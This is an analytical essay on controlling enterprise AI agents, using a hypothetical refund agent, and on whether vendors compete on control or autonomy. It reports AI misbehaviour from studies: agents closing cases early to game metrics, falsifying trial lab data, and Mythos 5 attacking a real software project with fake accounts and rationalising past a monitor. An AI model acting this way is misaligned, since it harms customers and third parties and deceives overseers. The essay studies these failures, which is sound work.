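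Research on low-impact AI tries to limit side effects directly. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed lowering an agent's score the more the world differs from how it would have been if nobody had switched the agent on. Someone has to decide which differences count and exempt the change the agent is supposed to make. Alexander Turner and colleagues later suggested penalising actions that change how well the agent could achieve other goals. The retailer could list things the refund agent should leave roughly unchanged, such as the number of repeat complaints and staff workload, and lower the agent's score if they get worse.

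Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, used the term "task-directed" for an AI that receives limited jobs from its user. It should be possible to finish each job in a limited time, with limited effort, while affecting only a limited part of the world. "Settle this claim under the returns policy in at most ten steps" is such a task, but "keep customers happy" is not, because it has no end. Ordinary software can enforce the ten-step limit, but the model still has to interpret the rest of the task.

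### Whether permission limits are enough

One could argue that a company doesn't need to worry about an agent's goals if it controls what the agent can do:

1. An agent can cause harm only by acting.
2. The platform controls every action the agent takes.
3. If each permitted action is acceptable, any use of those actions is acceptable.
4. Therefore, a company that permits only acceptable actions prevents harm.

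The first premise is true only if "acting" includes both writing a reply and failing to do something. An agent can cost a customer $60 without calling an action if it wrongly says that the returns period has ended. It can also do so by never passing on a claim it can't settle, because a list of permitted actions can't make it hand the claim over.

The second premise leaves out people, who can act on the agent's behalf. Suppose the refund agent, which has a $200 limit, hands a $450 claim to an employee with the note "Damage confirmed, customer has waited three weeks, please pay today." If the note is false and the employee believes it, the retailer loses $450. The agent's limit doesn't apply because the employee makes the payment.

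Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did something similar in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing its hacking skills. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

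The third premise fails because acceptable actions can combine into an unacceptable result, as when an agent splits a large refund into small ones. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulated company to study how this happens across several agents. Five service agents, including ones for support, billing and customer retention, can each credit a customer up to a limit. Each credit may be within its agent's limit while the total exceeds the company's cap. A test that measures only completed tasks would miss this problem, because the customer's request still succeeds. Ma and colleagues therefore use payment records from the whole process to check whether the total exceeds the cap.

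Different actions can also do more harm together than separately. Suppose the retailer's agent can change a delivery address and send a replacement for a broken item. Changing an address does little harm if no parcel is on its way, and a replacement normally goes to the customer who bought the item. But someone who has broken into a customer's account could have the agent change the address to their own and then send a replacement kettle there.

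Such combinations multiply as the list of actions grows. An agent with ten actions has 100 possible sequences of two, counting repeats. An eleventh action adds 21 more, but a reviewer may examine only the new action. Salesforce advises companies to start small and give an agent more autonomy only once they have evidence that it works. This is sensible, but evidence collected with ten actions doesn't cover the sequences the eleventh makes possible.

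The argument does work for harms that a single system can add up and block. If the payment system caps payments from the agent's account at $5,000 a day, the agent can't pay more, whatever its goal and however it combines its actions. But the retailer has no such system for counting customers who deserved a refund and gave up trying to get one.

### Closing cases early

Nancy Xu, a vice president at Salesforce, predicted that in 2026 companies would move from giving agents instructions to giving them goals. Her examples were improving customer satisfaction, growing the sales pipeline, and reducing time to resolution. The forecast came from a company that sells agents, but Salesforce's sales agent Hunter now works roughly this way.

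Suppose the retailer tells its refund agent to reduce time to resolution, and adds an action for closing cases. Each week there are 600 simple claims that take two hours and 400 difficult ones that take 48 hours, often because the warehouse has to inspect a return. The agent finds it can close the difficult ones after an hour with a polite message inviting the customer to write again if the problem continues. Half of those customers write again. The system counts their messages as new cases, which the agent also closes after an hour.

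| What the agent does | Cases | Total hours | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles every claim properly | 1,000 | 20,400 | 20.4 hours |
| Closes difficult claims after an hour | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 hours |
| Does the same when customers write again | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1.5 hours |

The average improves when customers complain a second time, because each repeat complaint adds another short case.

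None of the agent's permission limits prevents this. The claims fall within its topic, and both its list of actions and its account permissions allow it to close cases. No confidential data leaves the system, and no payment exceeds $200. The retailer wouldn't normally require a supervisor to approve each closure, and closed cases don't go to a person. The agent is therefore permission-bounded with respect to large refunds, but not to leaving 400 customers without an answer.

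At least one company seems to have had this problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints about agents from Reddit. One user wrote that an agent measured by how fast it resolved support tickets began marking them as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. The account is anonymous and unverified. Cases in which an agent appeared to succeed without doing what the user wanted made up 1.9% of the 6,623 failures in the collection. The researchers warn that such shares don't show how common a failure is, since people post about what they notice.

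Experiments have produced similar behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight tasks where they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales agent couldn't reach its quota with valid sales but could log an invalid one. In another, a customer service agent could get better ratings by leaving out the feedback link when a customer was angry. Every leading model tested took such shortcuts in most of the tasks, at least some of the time. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness greatly reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Many of these models are now several generations old.

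*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), whose current version includes newer models, puts agents in 40 situations where a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one version of each situation, the prompt tells the agent to achieve the result. In the other, it only mentions that the result is important. Across both versions, the share of runs in which a model deliberately broke a rule ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.5 did so in 21.2% of runs overall. Its rate was higher when the prompt only mentioned the target (25%) than when it demanded the result (17.5%), so softer wording isn't a dependable remedy.

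In one of these situations, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a medical trial but found only 30. It changed the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify, and described the original results as data entry errors. Making the results read-only would have prevented this. The retailer can't block case closures in the same way, because its agent has to close cases to do its job.

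A condition in the action's code could keep a case open until the retailer has paid a refund, rejected the claim under a named rule or received the customer's confirmation. The agent could still lower its average by immediately passing every difficult claim to staff, or by asking customers "May I close this for now?" Preventing this would require more conditions, and the agent would still have a reason to look for other workarounds.

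Changing the goal reduces that reason, though the theories differ in how well they would work here:

- **Satisficing.** With a target of 24 hours, the honest average of 20.4 hours is already good enough. If the retailer set the target at 12 hours, the agent would again have a reason to close cases early.
- **Quantilizing.** If staff closed 5% of their own cases too early, and these were the fastest, an agent choosing from the fastest 10% would do so half the time.
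- **Low impact.** A penalty for repeat complaints would count the 200 customers who write again but not the 200 who give up.
- **Task-directed AI.** The agent would receive one claim at a time, with instructions to settle it under the policy, and no average to improve.

The last option suits the refund agent best. The retailer's staff would watch the average and decide how to improve it. But the retailer would then give up the kind of agent Xu describes, one that works out for itself how to produce a result.

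### Whether bounded goals are enough

The opposite argument is that permissions don't matter if the goal is right, because an agent misuses a permission only when doing so helps it reach its goal. An agent whose only goal is to settle a claim for a kettle could have an administrator's account and never open the payroll records, since reading them wouldn't help settle the claim. Companies already trust many employees in this way. A bounded goal would also guard against harms that nobody thought to forbid, which a list of permissions can't do.

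The first step of this argument does not account for mistakes, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, or for planted instructions, which can make an agent pursue someone else's goal. Narrow permissions reduce the damage in both cases.

The main weakness is that a company can't inspect an agent's goals the way it can inspect its permissions. An administrator can list the account's roles and test the refund limit directly. The retailer can read the goal it wrote in the instructions, but the model's training affects how it acts on that text, and no setting shows the goal that results. The retailer has to infer that goal from the agent's behaviour and from what the model writes about it.

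*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) warns that an agent's answer to an employee may not show what the agent did. Li and colleagues found that models that had acted under pressure to meet a target often judged their own conduct unethical when they reviewed it afterwards. The refund agent might therefore say, when asked, that it shouldn't close unresolved cases, even if it does close them.

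### Models that went beyond their task

The July 2026 test at AISI is the best-documented example of a model with a limited task and many ways to carry it out. Mythos 5 had to retrieve one protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off. A task with a clear end was not enough to make the model goal-bounded, because the task didn't determine how far the model would go to complete it.

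Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment before the attack, with software simulating the internet. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, the model still attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well reduced this to three of 25 samples, but like other limits set by instructions, it didn't always work.

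The model often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It cited, for example, a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think training to complete tasks probably caused it, though they had no access to details of the training. Such reasoning could also mislead software that monitors what a model writes. If the refund agent wrote "the customer seems satisfied" before each early closure, a monitor might accept the explanation.

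The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking tests. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and when it didn't, they looked for an explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
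| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. Obstacles seem to have stopped GPT-5.5, so it might attack if an attack were easier. Opus 5.5 seems to have treated the attack as outside its task, which is closer to a bounded goal. But the newer Claude models suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, so they might behave differently elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its score of 32% hard to interpret.

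These were all hacking tests, so they are better evidence about models than about the risks of a particular business agent. A refund agent with two or three actions, for example, can't submit code to a software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI decided not to release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had scrapped the model's October launch because its researchers had raised concerns (published by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told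 users about its work. Neither report gives test results, so they don't show how often the model exceeded its task or by how much.

OpenAI had already had trouble with a model it built to work for long periods. The company explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence gives such a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. When staff used the model, it failed in some ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited use. A company that gives an agent a goal to pursue for several weeks should expect short test conversations to miss some problems too.

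The retailer can test whether its refund agent stays within $200 because of its goal or only because of its permissions. It could give a copy of the agent an extra action that appears to pay any amount but is connected to a fake payment system. If the copy uses this action for a $450 claim, only the permissions kept the agent within $200. If it never does so in several hundred requests like this, its goal probably keeps it within the limit too, provided that it doesn't recognise the test. The retailer should keep the real limit in either case, since the next version of the model may behave differently.

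## Whether vendors compete on control or on autonomy

The limits a retailer can set depend on what vendors build, and vendors build what they expect to sell. Vendors competing on control will probably keep adding ways to restrict, check and stop agents, while those competing on autonomy will probably let agents do more and more work with less supervision. Vendors promise both, so this section splits the question into four claims that evidence could refute.

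| Claim | False of control if | False of autonomy if |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors advertise it | Keynotes rarely mention limits | Keynotes rarely mention unsupervised work |
| Vendors build it | Limits remain announcements, or arrive long after the agents they apply to | Agents in use still wait for a person at each step |
| Vendors charge for it | Limits come free with the agents | The price is the same however much an agent does alone |
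| It wins customers | Buyers are just as happy with weaker limits | Buyers are just as happy with agents that do less alone |

### Keynotes and the limits behind them

| Date | Main message | Limits at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Salesforce launches "autonomous agents" | Topics, lists of actions, written instructions and hand-over to staff |
| October 2024 | Microsoft announces "autonomous agents" for Copilot Studio | The agents aren't yet in preview; a log of their runs follows in November |
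| December 2024 | Salesforce promotes "digital labor" | Makers can't yet script the steps within a topic |
| October 2025 | Salesforce promises predictable agents | Agent Script is a pilot, and becomes generally available in February 2026 |
| May 2026 | ServiceNow presents an "Autonomous Workforce" and demands determinism | Role masking and supervised tools; a broader kill switch is due in August |
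| September 2026 | Salesforce announces a "trusted" foundation for agents and pilots one that pursues goals for weeks | Agent Script; the new console is due in February 2027 at the earliest |
| November 2026 | Microsoft starts to roll out Autopilot and tells companies to keep authority over AI | Agent 365; identities for other vendors' agents are due by the end of December |

In 2024 vendors mostly advertised how much work agents could do. Salesforce said its Atlas Reasoning Engine "autonomously analyzes data, makes decisions, and completes tasks". A month later, Microsoft announced ten ready-made agents for Dynamics 365, its business software, in *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before*. In December, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, described agents as an opportunity worth several trillion dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Dawn of digital labor* (2024).

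These agents had limits, but vendors presented them as a reassurance and autonomy as the reason to buy. A refund agent built in October 2024, for example, could use only the actions on its list, and Microsoft soon gave people who built agents a log of which runs had succeeded or failed.

In October 2025, Salesforce shifted its emphasis toward making agents predictable. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* reports that about three-quarters of the 1,443 sessions at Salesforce's annual conference mentioned the word "agent". Nancy Xu, a Salesforce vice president, told Tech Brew that making agents predictable at scale was one of the biggest barriers for companies that had tried them and then run into problems in full use. Xu said an agent that doesn't verify a user's identity first isn't one "you can use at scale". Salesforce had a commercial reason to address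 this, because only 12,000 of its more than 150,000 customers were using Agentforce.

ServiceNow promoted both autonomy and control at its conference in May 2026. Its Autonomous Workforce is a set of AI specialists for IT, personnel, finance, security and other departments. *ServiceNow just unveiled an AI workforce that can run your entire company* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them as completing whole business processes "without human intervention". Amit Zavery, the company's president, said that "advisory AI has run its course". According to Lichtenberg, chief executive Bill McDermott said at the conference that AI for companies "has to be deterministic, and it has to be right every time."

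Zavery explained that the two messages fit together because a language model produces recommendations, which may vary, while fixed workflows carry out the work. A fixed workflow can still be wrong. If someone enters a refund limit of $2,000 instead of $200, the workflow will apply the wrong limit every time.

Microsoft also paired autonomy with control in November 2026. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced that Autopilot was starting to reach customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. According to Hinchcliffe (2026), in *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise*, Autopilot can move a project forward or do recurring work with its own identity, memory and tools. In the Ignite keynote, chief executive Satya Nadella told companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Hinchcliffe notes that when an agent keeps working after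 an employee closes the app, somebody has to decide who checks the work the next day.

Vendors have advertised autonomy throughout, and since late 2025 they have also advertised control. They have advertised both before the products were widely available. Agent Script became generally available four months after it was announced, and Autopilot is still in early access. These keynotes are a small selection. A better test would have people who don't know the research question count how much time every keynote spends on limits and on unsupervised work.

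One later change suggests a move away from both messages. In September 2026, Salesforce removed "Agentforce" from the names of some of its biggest products, less than a year after adding it to about two dozen. Dina (2026), in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*, found that the sales product was called Sales Cloud again, but that Salesforce still promised autonomy on the product's page with the line "Agents handle the grind."

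### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent evidence on what vendors build. It covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates, that could do most of a task alone, use tools to change things, and handle loosely worded goals. Each agent also had to be publicly available and either attract a lot of interest or come from a major developer. The list includes Agentforce, Microsoft's Copilot agents and ServiceNow's AI Agents.

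For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They didn't test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The index rates autonomy by what is left for the user to do:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user directs the work and makes the decisions.
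- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent plan and do the work together.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for advice.
- **Level 4, approver.** The user only approves certain steps.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent works alone and the user watches.

Thirteen of the 30 are enterprise platforms. Building an agent on one of these is at level 1 or 2, because people choose the triggers, actions and limits. Once in use, the agents often run at levels 3 to 5, and an event such as a new email can start them with no one involved. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms where they found this, including Copilot Studio but not Agentforce or ServiceNow.

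People therefore exercise most of their control before the agent starts. HubSpot's Breeze, another of the 13, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. A buyer who knew only the default could expect more supervision than the agent will have.

The index also counts how often researchers found no public information in eight fields about safety, testing and social impact.

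| Type of agent | Fields with no information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms (13) | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents (5) | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat agents (12) | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All (30) | 135 of 240 | 56% |

Enterprise platforms did worst, although their vendors talk about control the most. Their agents don't necessarily have the weakest limits, because a vendor can build a good limit and publish nothing about it. Staufer and colleagues found that these vendors define safety mainly as compliance and data security, and usually leave it to customers to set up guardrails. Seven of the 13 describe optional guardrails but not sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment where it can't affect other systems).

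Missing test results are stronger evidence of what vendors compete on. Vendors that competed on how well their limits work would have a reason to publish measurements. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability scores, but only four, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had a safety report on the agent itself rather than its underlying model. According to the AI Agent Index, 13 agents (not the same group as the 13 enterprise platforms) had reached the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent for only four of them.

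The index includes only agents with a fair amount of autonomy, so it can't show whether the market as a whole is moving towards autonomy. Its information also ends in December 2025, before Agent Script became generally available and ServiceNow extended AI Control Tower to many more platforms.

Acquisitions are another sign of what vendors want to build. In early 2026 ServiceNow bought Veza, which maps who has permission to do what, and Armis, which tracks a company's devices. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, Salesforce bought the customer service start-up Fin for $3.6 billion and agreed to buy Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. These deals suggest that ServiceNow has been buying technology for control while Salesforce has been buying technology for autonomy, though each company also builds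 the other kind itself.

### What each way of charging rewards

Vendors can charge for agents by the conversation, the action, the user or the outcome. Because list prices change and large customers negotiate, hypothetical prices make the incentives easier to compare.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent has 10,000 conversations a month, uses two billed actions in each, and hands 32% of them to staff. The retailer then makes the agent stricter by adding a damage check, which is billed as a third action and raises the share handed to staff to 40%. The table shows how the vendor's monthly income changes if the retailer has 20 licensed employees.

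| Unit | Invented price | Income before | Income after | The vendor earns more if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | $1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Customers write more often |
| Action | $0.20 | $4,000 | $6,000 | The agent takes more steps |
| User | $200 | $4,000 | $4,000 | More employees have licences |
| Outcome | $1 per resolved case | $6,800 | $6,000 | The agent resolves more cases alone |

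If the vendor charges per outcome, it loses $800 a month under the stricter limit, so it would rather have the agent settle a doubtful claim than pass the claim to a person. Buyers like this pricing because they don't pay for failures, but that depends on the definition of "resolved". If a case counts as resolved when the customer stops writing, the vendor also gets paid for customers who give up. The retailer should therefore insist on a definition that doesn't treat a customer's silence alone as a resolution.

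A price per action has the opposite effect. The vendor earns money from the damage check, but also from any look-up the agent didn't need. The retailer might be tempted to save $2,000 a month by leaving the check out. It could probably keep the check and avoid the charge by putting the check inside the refund action's code, where it wouldn't count as a separate action.

If a vendor charges per conversation, its income stays the same when the agent becomes stricter, but it can earn more from poor service. If the agent closes a difficult claim early and the customer writes again, the vendor can charge twice. Charging per user removes this incentive and suits agents for employees. It doesn't suit a public chat, where customers have no licences, and the vendor loses income if the agent lets the retailer employ fewer people.

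A vendor that charges by any of these units earns nothing extra when a limit prevents a wrong refund. To charge for control, it would have to sell it separately, for instance as a governance console.

In May 2026, ServiceNow announced that every product and package would include all of AI Control Tower's capabilities, which it had previously sold as an add-on. Lichtenberg reports a different offer, in which any company could use the console free for a year, a saving that ServiceNow put at $2 million. The two offers may be for different customers. In either case, ServiceNow, the vendor that talks most about control, has made its main control product cheaper.

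ServiceNow can still profit from this. A company that has entered hundreds of agents in one console will find it hard to switch to another, and may buy more of ServiceNow's software. Companies also pay for some forms of control. Lichtenberg reports that ServiceNow's security and risk business passed $1 billion in annual contract value in 2025, but that figure covers much more than AI agents.

Microsoft now presents Agent 365 partly as a way to manage spending on AI. Salesforce hadn't set a price for its planned console when it announced the product. It is also changing how it charges for agents by increasingly including them in the licences customers already buy, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*. This approach is closest to charging per user.

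Salesforce shows investors how much customers use its AI by counting "Agentic Work Units", each of which is one task completed by an agent. This measure favours autonomy, because a mistaken $60 refund would presumably count as one unit, just like a correct one, while a refund blocked by a limit might count as none.

### What sales and surveys can show

Salesforce has published the most figures, but they measure different things. In December 2025, Salesforce (2025) reported more than 9,500 paid Agentforce deals, two months after saying 12,000 customers used the product. If the two counts are comparable, roughly a fifth of those customers weren't paying for it. Agentforce and Salesforce's data platform, Data 360, together had annual recurring revenue of nearly $1.4 billion, up 114% in a year.

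Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025) adds that the number of Agentforce accounts in production had risen 70% from a year earlier. The comparison is puzzling because Agentforce had been generally available for only a few days by the end of the same quarter in 2024.

By early 2026 Agentforce alone was bringing in about $1.2 billion a year, 205% more than a year before. The figures don't show how much of that growth, if any, came from the better control offered by Agent Script, which became generally available in February. Sales were already growing quickly before then, the underlying models were improving, and Salesforce was putting agents into more of its products.

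Outsiders can no longer track Agentforce's revenue. Salesforce (2026) said that Agentforce was now so deeply embedded in its applications that it would report revenue in two broad categories, and its results of 2 December 2026 had no separate figure for the product. The company instead reported 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) notes that the count covers AI "features" as well as agents. Faisal cites the news site Semafor's observation that companies tend to stop publishing a number when it no longer helps them, but this doesn't prove that the revenue fell.

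ServiceNow's figures mostly measure autonomy. The company says that its own AI specialist resolves IT requests 99% faster than people do, and that specialists across its customers resolve 91% of cases without reassignment. It doesn't report how many of those resolutions were wrong or how many forbidden actions its limits stopped. Its security customers do report results for control. One financial institution, for example, removed 96% of the dormant accounts that software had been using. Fortune, which published these figures, is a ServiceNow partner.

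Surveys add little about why buyers choose a platform:

- **McKinsey**, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025. Staufer and colleagues cite its finding that 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, and warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest.
- **TD Cowen**, an investment bank, surveyed Salesforce's partners, the firms that help customers install its software. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reports that a third saw strong interest in Agentforce in August 2026, 56% expected it later, and 11% saw little. TechRadar doesn't give the sample size.
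- **KeyBanc Capital Markets**, another investment bank, found that many customers' data wasn't good enough for agents, according to the same article. TechRadar gives no sample size for this study either.

The complaints in the two banks' studies were about poor data and an immature product. An agent that skips identity checks could count as immature, so some of the complaints may be about control. In TechRadar's account of the studies, neither bank asked buyers whether better limits would have persuaded them.

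Vendors also interpret outside research to suit their message. Zavery told financial analysts that Gartner, a research firm, expected 40% of agent projects to fail by 2027 because companies don't govern them. According to TechRadar, the same forecast predicted cancellations for reasons such as "unclear business value". Better governance wouldn't save a project whose benefits don't justify its cost.

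A vendor could measure how control affects sales by offering a new limit, such as approval by phone, to a random half of the companies trying its platform and comparing how many in each half become paying customers. No vendor has published such an experiment. Comparing customers who use many limits with those who use few could mislead, because careful companies may be better at running software projects in general.

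### Pressure from AI laboratories

The companies that make language models also sell agents directly to businesses. OpenAI's Agent Builder and Google's Gemini Enterprise are among the AI Agent Index's 13 enterprise platforms. Xu told Tech Brew that some Salesforce customers had gone to the big model companies and got an agent working right away, but that the agent failed in wider use because it didn't follow their business processes.

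This threatens Salesforce and ServiceNow in particular, because almost every agent in the index runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An agent platform can't easily claim better reasoning than its model supplier, but it can claim to hold the customer's records and enforce the customer's rules.

Salesforce has made control its main argument to customers who use the laboratories' products. In August 2026 it announced Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic that began with a plugin that lets salespeople use Salesforce from inside Claude. Benioff said in the announcement (Salesforce, 2026), "Probabilistic intelligence alone doesn't run a company, and deterministic systems don't reason." The plugin sends its actions through Salesforce so that the customer's business rules apply.

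Similar arrangements followed with Microsoft's Copilot in November and OpenAI's ChatGPT in December. Wheatley reports that Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, said customers' existing permissions, workflows and controls "carry through" to these products. The ChatGPT version can also connect to OpenAI's autonomous agents, called Dots.

Applying a user's existing permissions to an agent is useful, but any faults in those permissions apply too. An administrator who can read payroll can still read it through Claude or ChatGPT. Salesforce's rules also cover only actions that pass through Salesforce, so a rule there about discounts might not stop Claude from promising a discount in an email sent through another connector. Hinchcliffe points out that with Copilot, Salesforce governs changes to its records and Microsoft governs the emails and chats behind them. To find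 out why a record is wrong, a company may need evidence from both.

In *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*, Millward (2026) quotes Benioff as saying that the most advanced models "depend on" customer management software instead of replacing it. Benioff cited a sixfold rise in agents' use of Salesforce through two technical interfaces as evidence. This rise shows that agents need the records, but not that Salesforce will earn as much from agents as from employees' licences, which Benioff called "durable".

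Anthropic is a supplier, customer and potential rival of Salesforce. Claude is the default model in Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat product, and Anthropic uses Salesforce to manage its own customers. Each therefore has something to lose by trying to replace the other, at least for now.

The laboratories can compete on control too. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had the most thorough safety reports. These reports mostly cover how a model behaves, whereas Salesforce and ServiceNow enforce rules about what an agent can do in a particular business. The retailer needs to know about both, since a well-behaved model can have too much access, and restricting a model doesn't ensure that it pursues the right goal.

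### Three readings of the evidence

On one reading, vendors compete on control, because customers can get similar reasoning from any vendor and so choose a platform for its limits and records. The best evidence is that competing platforms run on the same few models. Salesforce's partnerships also fit this reading, because the customer gets the reasoning from Anthropic or OpenAI and the rules from Salesforce.

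But customers also have years of data in Salesforce, so they may stay because moving it would be expensive. ServiceNow includes its console in every package, which would be hard to explain if customers paid mainly for control, except as a way of selling something else.

Vendors use control as a selling point, sometimes before customers can use the controls. ServiceNow demonstrated its kill switch three months before the planned general release. The company promised to stop any agent anywhere, but the later release notes cover far fewer platforms. Salesforce announced a console that customers can't yet use. Few vendors have published tests of how well their limits work.

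Some vendor claims about control are only advertising, but limits as a whole do restrict what agents can do. A role mask removes a role, and a condition in Agent Script can hide an action such as a refund until the condition is met. Salesforce also rebuilt its engine to make scripted steps possible, which suggests that it treats control as more than a slogan.

**Control helps vendors sell autonomy.** On this reading, companies want agents to do more work alone, but will only risk it with limits in place, so they pay for the limits. An essay by Salesforce calls this "trustable autonomy". In it, Matt Fisher of the consulting firm Deloitte describes executives who ask for an agent with "total freedom" until they hear from their lawyers. Louise Barrere of Accenture, another consulting firm, describes AI agents at insurers that pay small claims on their own but need a person's approval above a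 set amount. Without that threshold, the insurer might not let the agent pay any claims.

Salesforce's Agentic Enterprise Index, which draws on the company's usage data, reports that manufacturers, financial firms and health organisations use agents for a wider range of complex tasks, including changing records, than technology companies and retailers do. Manufacturing, finance and health care have strict rules or complicated operations, so one might expect them to give agents the least autonomy. PenFed, a credit union for members of the US armed forces and their families, has an agent that can transfer money, but only for customers who have logged in to their bank accounts.

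This reading fits the evidence best. It explains why vendors promise unsupervised work and strict limits in keynotes on the same day, why the console is free, and why people control agents closely while building them but hardly at all afterwards. It is not conclusive, because most of the evidence comes from companies that sell agents or advise on them. The usage data also leave out businesses that stopped using agents, and health and manufacturing each account for less than half a percent of the tasks.

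If control is the product, as in the first reading, buyers should keep paying for more of it, whereas if control matters because it permits autonomy, as in the third, extra limits should help sales only up to a point. The Salesforce essay warns of agents so restricted that they do little but apologise for not being able to answer. A company would have no reason to buy such an agent, however well it stayed within its limits.
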